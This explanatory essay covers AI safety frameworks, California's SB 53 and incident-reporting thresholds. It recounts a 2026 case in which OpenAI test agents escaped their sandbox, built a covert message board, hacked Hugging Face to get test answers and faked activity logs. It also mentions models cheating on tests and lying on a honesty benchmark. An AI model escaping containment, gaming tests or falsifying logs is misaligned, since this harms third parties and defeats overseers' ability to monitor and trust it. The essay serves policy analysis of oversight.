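# Why AI governance plans fail when events test them, and what makes them binding

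## What AI safety plans are and what must happen for one to work

An AI safety plan is a written statement of what a company or a government will do if an AI system proves dangerous. The dangers are mostly extreme, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or breaks into well-defended computer systems. Since 2023 many frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have published such plans, and three American states have since passed laws that require them. In 2026 some of the events the plans were written for began to happen, so there is now evidence on whether a written plan leads anyone to act.

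### Three kinds of plan

The most common kind of AI safety plan is the safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the first company to publish one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. In the central promise of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promises to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay the release of new ones, if its ability to build stronger models exceeds its ability to meet the safety requirements for them. Anthropic wrote this promise alone and could remove it without anyone else's agreement.

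Companies also make promises together, usually at a government's invitation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to write safety frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Because such a pledge is public and shared, one signatory cannot quietly reword it. But like Anthropic's, it was a voluntary commitment, since no law obliged the companies to sign it or keep it.

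The third kind is a statute. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework, and must also "implement" and "comply with" it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes this wording; it is a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Legislators left much of the content to the companies, but because a developer must "comply with" its own framework, breaking it now breaks the law. This brings the framework closer to a binding commitment, which is a promise with a penalty for breach that the party making it cannot cancel by itself.

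AI companies can keep voluntary commitments and legal compliance in separate documents, so a well-known promise may not be in the text that a state can enforce. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a long-standing safety framework that includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents, and the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes the policy as voluntary.

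### From White House pledges to state law

In July 2023, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Anthropic published its safety framework on 19 September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published a similar one some months later. When Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) came out in September 2024, those three were still the only industry leaders with relatively detailed frameworks. The companies that signed commitments in Seoul had promised theirs by the next summit, in France in early 2025. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework.

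States then turned to legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared these laws with rival proposals and found that the most demanding proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. Mirroring industry practice made agreement easier, but it also means that whatever the companies left out of their frameworks is likely to be missing from the laws.

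### The seven steps between text and action

Most of these plans take the form of if-then commitments. In the standard version, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay the model's release if it has to (Karnofsky, 2024). Mitigations, or safeguards, are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as blocking dangerous requests or protecting the model from theft. Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is political, because people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what should follow if it arrives.

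Between such a sentence and any action lie seven steps:

1. An event meets the trigger, the condition that sets the plan's duties in motion.
2. Someone notices the event.
3. Someone judges that it crosses the threshold, the level at which the trigger counts as met.
4. Someone with authority decides to act.
5. The organisation is able to carry out the decision.
6. Outsiders can check what the organisation did.
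7. Failure to act has a cost.

OpenAI went through most of this sequence in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of dangerous capability that the company tracks. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must have them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, among other things, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

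The event was the growing skill of an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI detected this within days because it was testing the model during development. However, METR found that three of the twelve frameworks do not specify when or how often the developer will run its tests.

Judging the results was harder. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It did not state that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. As worded, the framework's test is whether a model has *reached* Critical, so a less cautious company could have spent those three and a half weeks gathering evidence and changing nothing.

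The decision to act was internal to OpenAI, where a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI then paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky behaviour. On 18 August it told reporters that it had paused training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause at this threshold, and the company had never paused any part of development over safety until then.

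It is hard to say how much of this the if-then clause caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, Astra's test results and the July incident in which OpenAI's AI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but that the attack had underscored the urgency. A company with no framework might also have slowed down after the same events.

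The remaining two steps were the weakest. OpenAI committed to letting government agencies and safety organisations of its own choosing test Astra's capabilities. Such tests can confirm or correct the judgement about the threshold, but they cannot show whether the paused work stayed paused. Because OpenAI did act, the consequences of ignoring its framework were not tested. A company that ignores its framework risks embarrassment and, in California, perhaps a legal penalty if the clause in question belongs to the framework that the law covers.

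### Why many likely steps can make an unlikely whole

Political scientists have studied the gap between decisions and their execution for half a century. The classic text is Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (third edition 1984, first published 1973), which is about a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California. The agency was to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, a private company would lease the terminal and expand, and the expansion would create permanent jobs for minority workers. According to O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the project had funding, apparent local goodwill and little conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character", because many participants had to give approvals and then keep to what they had agreed.

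Their explanation is that when a programme needs a series of agreements, each likely but not certain, the chance of getting all of them is the product of the separate chances, which shrinks quickly as agreements are added. If each of the seven steps above has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 80% per step, it is about 21%. For the whole sequence to have a 90% chance, each step needs a chance of about 98.5%.

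The arithmetic holds only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at the next. If each step succeeds 90% of the time but all the failures fall in the same cases, perhaps because one company in ten never meant to keep its promise, the whole sequence also succeeds 90% of the time. If the failures never coincide, each step fails in a different tenth of the cases, and the sequence succeeds 30% of the time. A 90% success rate at each step is therefore compatible with any overall rate between 30% and 90%.

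For AI companies, the failures probably do cluster. A developer in a hurry to release a model has reason to test less thoroughly, to read an ambiguous result as safe, and to overrule an employee who wants to stop. If the odds for each step stay the same, this clustering raises the overall success rate above 48%. But it also concentrates the failures in the cases where the pressure was greatest, so the higher rate helps less if those cases involve the most dangerous models.

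People can also retry a failed step. If every failed step gets one second attempt at the same odds, each step's chance of success rises to 99% and the whole plan's to 93%. OpenAI did something like this with Astra when it announced a provisional judgement and then a firmer one. But AI developers often lack the time to retry. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes supporting a long laboratory trial to clarify how much its models raise biological risk. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Some failures allow no second attempt, since a developer cannot secure a model that thieves have already copied.

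*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) went further and tested the whole model. It concluded that Pressman and Wildavsky's "proof" depends on its assumptions, that their probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how implementation works. The seven steps support this criticism. Outside checking and a penalty for failure, unlike noticing, are not strictly required, because a company can pause training with nobody watching and no penalty expected, as OpenAI more or less did. Checking and penalties mainly make the earlier steps more likely, especially when keeping the promise is expensive.

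The 48% is therefore not an estimate of how often AI safety plans work, and nobody has the data to make one. Focusing on failure can also make the picture too gloomy. *Never the twain shall meet?*, which compares two traditions in implementation research, reports that critics nicknamed the field's early studies "misery research" for their attention to failure. Plans for AI do sometimes work. Besides OpenAI's pause, there is the example of Anthropic, which in May 2025 could not be sure that its models were below the threshold and switched on the stricter safeguards that its policy called for. The multiplication still shows how much one bad step can do. Six steps at 99% and one at 50% give 47%, almost the same as seven steps at 90%, and improving the six good ones would add almost nothing.

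### Three kinds of failure

When a plan does fail to produce action, it fails in one of three ways, and each needs its own remedy.

A plan may not cover the event that occurs. According to METR's survey, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks in December 2025. If a Meta model had escaped its operators' control without creating any of those risks, Meta could have complied fully with its framework without responding to the escape.

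A plan may cover an event, but people may not follow it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories to the Seoul pledge. Ten months after the pledge's deadline, six of them were not among the twelve companies that METR listed as having published frameworks: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Lapses can also be tiny. Anthropic admits, on the version history page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse.

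A plan can also fail because its author removes a duty that was about to take effect. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, though many of the changes are harmless and some make the policy stricter. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the matching security standard no longer required protection against certain company insiders stealing a model. The company called this a minor revision. In a much larger rewrite in February 2026, it turned the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone.

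A plan can also fall short of its goal even when everyone carries it out. The policy scholars Hogwood and Gunn call this "unsuccessful implementation" and separate it from "non-implementation", where the policy never takes effect as intended. *Policy implementation and financial incentives for nurses in South Africa* applies their scheme to a pay reform. If a company installs safeguards on time and attackers then defeat them, that is unsuccessful implementation. It raises a technical question about the safeguards, whereas the three failures above concern whether anyone installs them at all.

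The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. Penalizing a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to comply, but does nothing about events the framework leaves out. The company may also respond by promising less, or by amending a promise before it would break it.

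## Triggers: the events a plan says it will respond to

A plan's trigger determines which events it covers, and plans for dangerous AI mostly use three kinds. A duty can begin when a model does harm, when tests show that it has a dangerous ability, or when a developer trains it with more than a set amount of computing power (compute).

Harm is the easiest trigger to recognise, but it comes last. A harm trigger misses every close call, and it misses events whose damage comes later, such as the theft of a model that has not yet been used. Ability triggers can work earlier, because a company can test for a skill before anyone misuses it. But they miss skills that nobody tested for, and the testing can be dangerous. Compute triggers can work before the model exists, because a developer has to plan and pay for the training and so knows roughly how much compute it will need. But compute measures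 the size of the effort, and a small effort can also produce something dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for Californian legislators, quotes an expert panel's warning that thresholds differ in "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability".

California's SB 53 uses all three kinds of trigger. A compute threshold decides which models the law covers, large developers must describe their own ability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents depends mostly on harm. The developer of a model below the compute threshold has no duty to report an incident, however much harm the model does.

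### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block such activity and relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models had got out of this environment. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and, without any human telling them to, had broken into its systems to get them.

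Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first signs appeared in May. During training, agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff rebuilt the affected system and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

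By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and from about 10 July they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day.

The models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). An outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody was hurt, and the known financial damage was small.

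The incident shows a weakness in ability triggers, because it happened while OpenAI was measuring the ability. A plan that ties safeguards to test results does not protect anyone during the test. OpenAI's framework also ties the safeguards for a High model to its release, so a High model that stays inside the company never triggers them. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on these tests. It estimated that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

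### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 had been in force since January. It requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

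1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

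*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois define the term identically. Any gap in the definition therefore exists in all three states.

The July incident falls outside the first category, on model weights, because it injured nobody. Even if spies copied the weights of the most capable model in California, its developer would not have to report the theft under this category until someone was injured, and by then the state could do little about the copy.

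Catastrophic risk has a long definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
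- evade the control of its developer or user.

The agents' behaviour in July resembles both the unsupervised cyberattack and the evasion of control. But the damage came nowhere near the required scale.

The threshold for loss of control is lower, since one injured person is enough, but property damage does not count. If a model escaped and stole $900 million without injuring anyone, its developer would not have to report this as loss of control. Nor would the developer have to report it as catastrophic harm, because the loss was under $1 billion.

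Legislators chose this narrow scope. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments made to satisfy opponents limited some incident categories to events that cause actual harm. Deception is the only remaining category that doesn't require harm, and it is easy to overlook. The committee's own briefing for a hearing on the incident in August 2026 described the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion, but omitted deception.

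It is unclear whether the July incident counts as deception. Soon after OpenAI's first announcement, Arnold and Llerena went through the elements of that category and found none of them certain. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means of solving the task. Public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception considerably easier to argue.

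The statute's exception for tests covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, and the unauthorised messages began during training, which is not a test.

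The last element, that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise risk to some degree, and that an intrusion with little damage falls far short of mass injury. One could reasonably argue the opposite, because the agents did two of the things on the law's list of catastrophic conduct to a real company, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. The statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so a company's lawyers could defend either answer.

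### The state's answer

On 10 August two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow did not go through the four categories, so it is unclear how the office dealt with deception. He also acknowledged that the state had learned of the recent incidents from voluntary disclosures.

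Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said the law left "gaping holes" in the information available to the state. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to give a legal classification until the company had finished its investigation. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the hack.

When Mission Local asked about the gap, a spokesperson for the office replied that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is a fair description of the law, and the aim is sensible, because companies deal with minor security incidents all the time and an agency would learn little from a notice about each one. But a rule could leave out routine incidents and still cover a model that attacks another company without being told to.

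Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 makes some reports depend on facts that a report and a follow-up investigation would often establish. A reporting duty exists because companies know things that the government does not. Yet if an incident injures nobody and does no catastrophic damage, the law requires a report only if the incident involved deception and showed increased risk. The state's reporting form even has to ask why the incident qualifies.

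The dates in this case support them. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline starting then would have expired on 4 August. Snow gave the office's view on 10 August, and the public learned about the faked logs on 26 August. OpenAI may have known about the logs earlier, but the state would have learned of them in time only if OpenAI had volunteered the information.

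A report might not have settled much. The form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a form would leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the breach went unnoticed, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. OpenAI itself eventually answered the last question when it disclosed what its staff had seen in May.

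Events that injure nobody can still be worth reporting, because other companies may have the same problem. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing transcribed by CalMatters that an outside partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, while Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. By her account, the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, so these cases look even less like deception than OpenAI's. SB 53 arguably allowed OpenAI to stay silent, and if it had, Anthropic might never have found its own cases.

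### Compute thresholds and how they age

One of Anthropic's three cases involved a model that was not a frontier model, and Guru asked whether SB 53's compute threshold should be lower. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The California Legislature encourages, but does not require, incident reports for models below the threshold.

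The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the lower threshold covers about six times as many of the listed models.

These are outsiders' estimates, and SB 53 does not make developers publish the true figures. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. But the three models that Epoch places above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were all available by then. The threshold is less objective in practice than it appears if the chair of the committee that examined the bill and a specialist research group disagree about which models it covered.

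A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to reach the same ability with less training. Suppose that an ability needs 10²⁶ operations today and that the requirement falls threefold a year. Two years later it needs

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

After two years, the compute requirement is a ninth of California's threshold and just above Europe's. It drops below Europe's a few weeks later, about 2.1 years from the start. The threefold annual rate is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The tenfold fall from California's threshold to Europe's takes 3.3 years if the requirement halves each year, and one year if it falls tenfold each year.

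The companies that spend the most would probably stay above the threshold, since they tend to use efficiency gains to build larger models. Smaller companies' models would fall below it, as would the leading companies' own cheaper models. In its findings in SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may require more legislation.

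SB 53's total also leaves out the compute used to run a model after training. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries more approaches, can do things that it could not do quickly. In the same example, suppose that very long reasoning improves ability as much as tripling training compute. The ability that needed 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations of training would then need about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. Reasoning effort mattered in the July incident. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of it were the main drivers, and that some agents pursued riskier strategies as their effort increased.

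The agents also pooled their work through the message board, and OpenAI concluded that this let them do far more than any single agent could have done. A test of one agent working alone would miss that. OpenAI later measured how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during this test, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A threshold based on training compute would miss the effects of both pooled work and the setup around a model, because neither changes how much compute went into training.

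Compute is still useful as a first filter, because legislators must decide who has to write a plan before anyone knows what a new model can do. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run. The EU also uses a compute threshold as a first filter, but its AI Office can designate models below 10²⁵, taking into account criteria such as test results and number of users. A scientific panel can alert the office to models that the threshold misses. California considered letting its attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but dropped the idea.

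### The EU's law about uses

The EU added its compute threshold to fix a problem with an earlier trigger, intended use. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the heaviest duties applied to systems intended for particular purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone should get a loan. This made sense when most AI products did one job. But a general-purpose model can screen job applicants, write software and answer chemistry questions, and its developer need not intend any of these uses in particular. Such a developer could learn very little about its duties from a trigger based on intended use.

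ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU AI Act was still under negotiation. CSIS describes how the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to adapt the text to generative models, although the member states' negotiators were reluctant to put duties on frontier developers. The negotiators used the compute threshold in a US executive order from the same period as a benchmark. The final Act, passed in 2024, places basic documentation and copyright duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²³ operations. From 10²⁵ operations, developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act's wording is broad, and a separate code of practice supplies the detail.

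The EU was lucky that ChatGPT appeared before the Act passed. Had the Act already passed in its original form, the EU would have needed a new law or an amendment to cover the models that now cause the most concern. California's SB 53, by contrast, was already in force when the Hugging Face incident exposed its gaps.

Legislators who rush to respond to a surprise can also write triggers that are too narrow. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a draft of New York's RAISE Act included a special threshold for distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model. The threshold would not have covered any small, powerful models that developers might build with other techniques. New York removed the threshold from the final law.

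### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to require reports before anyone gets hurt. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm. More generally, they would require a report of any event likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception would be enough to require a report, but it would no longer be necessary.

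Under such a rule, OpenAI would arguably have had something to report in late May, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, some six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report might not have prevented the attack, because the information did not reach even the people at OpenAI who handled the July outage. But a legal duty would have given the team that noticed the behaviour a reason to tell someone more senior.

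A broad trigger could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and an agency could not usefully read about every attempt. A narrower trigger, such as intrusion into outside systems, would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic's review found three such intrusions in about 141,000 logs. For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena suggest a short initial notice with details to follow, so that reporting does not distract staff from containing the problem.

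The EU's code of practice covers more events than the American laws do. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone dies. But the EU's rules are aimed mainly at models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear what they require when the event is caused by a research prototype that nobody outside the company can use.

American law has a similar weakness. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, but it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so OpenAI's research model would never have needed a report. Companies may use their most capable models internally for months, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, so a new danger can first appear during internal use.

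SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, told colleagues in September 2025 that companies would instead send them confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, according to a second CalMatters transcript. The law does not define internal use, so a developer could argue that a test like OpenAI's does not count.

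Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only the assessments it carries out, with no minimum standard for them, it can reduce its obligations by assessing less. They propose regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum contents. A fixed schedule would also remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. The information would still have to reach people who can act on it, and under SB 53 only staff with a specific need to know can see internal-use reports.

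Another fix is to attach duties to the company instead of the model. SB 53 partly does this, since its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a company qualifies only if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it must report only incidents that involve such a model. A fully company-based rule would cover every model that a large developer trains or tests. It would include Anthropic's case with the smaller model without lowering the compute threshold for everyone else.

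Choosing a measure of size is difficult. A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. A Michigan bill instead uses a threshold of $100 million in compute spending over twelve months, and also requires that at least $5 million went into the model in question. Any measure of size leaves out a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Europe's power to designate individual models could cover that case if its AI Office learns about the model in time.

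## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

Developers can count the compute used to train a model, but deciding what the model can do takes judgment. Safety frameworks describe most ability thresholds in words. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, if it gives a novice "meaningful" help towards making a known biological or chemical weapon. Companies can't safely test that directly, so they test for related skills and then decide what the scores imply.

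### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower work such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study. The framework sets no time limit for a deep dive. A high score alone does not determine the group's finding, because the group has to weigh all the evidence, including how good the tests are.

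The company's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

For example, OpenAI used three tests to assess GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. Each test covered one of the skills that, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, all past cyberattacks that did severe harm had needed: finding useful flaws, automating the attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection.

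The new model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also completed 12 of 15 simulated network scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. Every earlier model had missed the required score on at least one test. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, the skill that OpenAI pairs with CVE-Bench, though it scored only about one challenge below the new model on that test.

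OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders who might interrupt an attack. Outside testing gave some evidence against a High rating, since the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence of High ability but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

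A company can try to avoid this kind of judgement by using a test score as the threshold. xAI, the maker of Grok, did so in August 2025, according to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later Grok model scored 49%. A numerical threshold makes the result harder to dispute, but the company can still dispute which models the threshold covers, and it has a reason to aim for a score just below the limit.

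Companies also decide when a model needs testing. Google promises in its framework to run new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google first replied that the older model's tests still applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests, but outsiders can't easily assess a threshold decision that rests on unpublished tests.

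### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty in biology. In February 2026 it wrote that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that a model's risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

The problem comes from what quick tests measure. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can presumably answer exam questions about laboratory work, but many models that can answer the questions could not guide the novice. Suppose that every dangerous model passes a test, that 80% of harmless models pass it too, and that the developer had put the chance of danger at 10% beforehand. After a pass, the chance is

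0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 12%.

The developer has learned almost nothing from the pass, whereas a fail would have ruled the danger out. If only 5% of harmless models passed, a pass would have raised the chance that the model was dangerous to 69%. These figures are invented, but they show why a test can be useful for years and then stop being useful once nearly every new model passes it.

Laboratory trials measure the danger more directly, but they are slow, and stronger models come out before they finish. If a trial finds that the older model is dangerous, its stronger successor probably is too, though this confirmation comes late. But the successor might still be dangerous even if the trial finds the older model safe.

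A company can deal with its own models by switching on stricter safeguards without proof that a threshold has been crossed, as Anthropic did in May 2025. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Being unsure whether a model had crossed one turned out to be a weak argument for that.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

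Once OpenAI had decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, it had to work out which duties followed. For "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning that the model deceives its developer or works against the developer's intentions. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal report on these safeguards. Whether OpenAI had complied therefore depended on whether the duty applied.

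The Midas Project complained that the framework did require the safeguards, and that OpenAI had broken it and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous", Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had published this reading in the system card on the day of the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

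Several outside readers found nothing ambiguous, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, held the same view. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and added that the stricter policy had been the right one.

Their reading is the more natural one. The framework describes the High level in a table, and the column of required safeguards doesn't make this safeguard conditional on autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk. But the framework gives some support to OpenAI's view that the requirement is connected to autonomy. In a separate table, the entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any category. That entry would add little for cybersecurity if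 a High rating alone were enough to trigger the requirement.

Mowshowitz also made an argument that holds even if OpenAI is right about the wording. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability to act autonomously, but also admitted that it had no robust test for this. Mowshowitz argued that, by the standard it used for cybersecurity, OpenAI should have treated the model as autonomous too.

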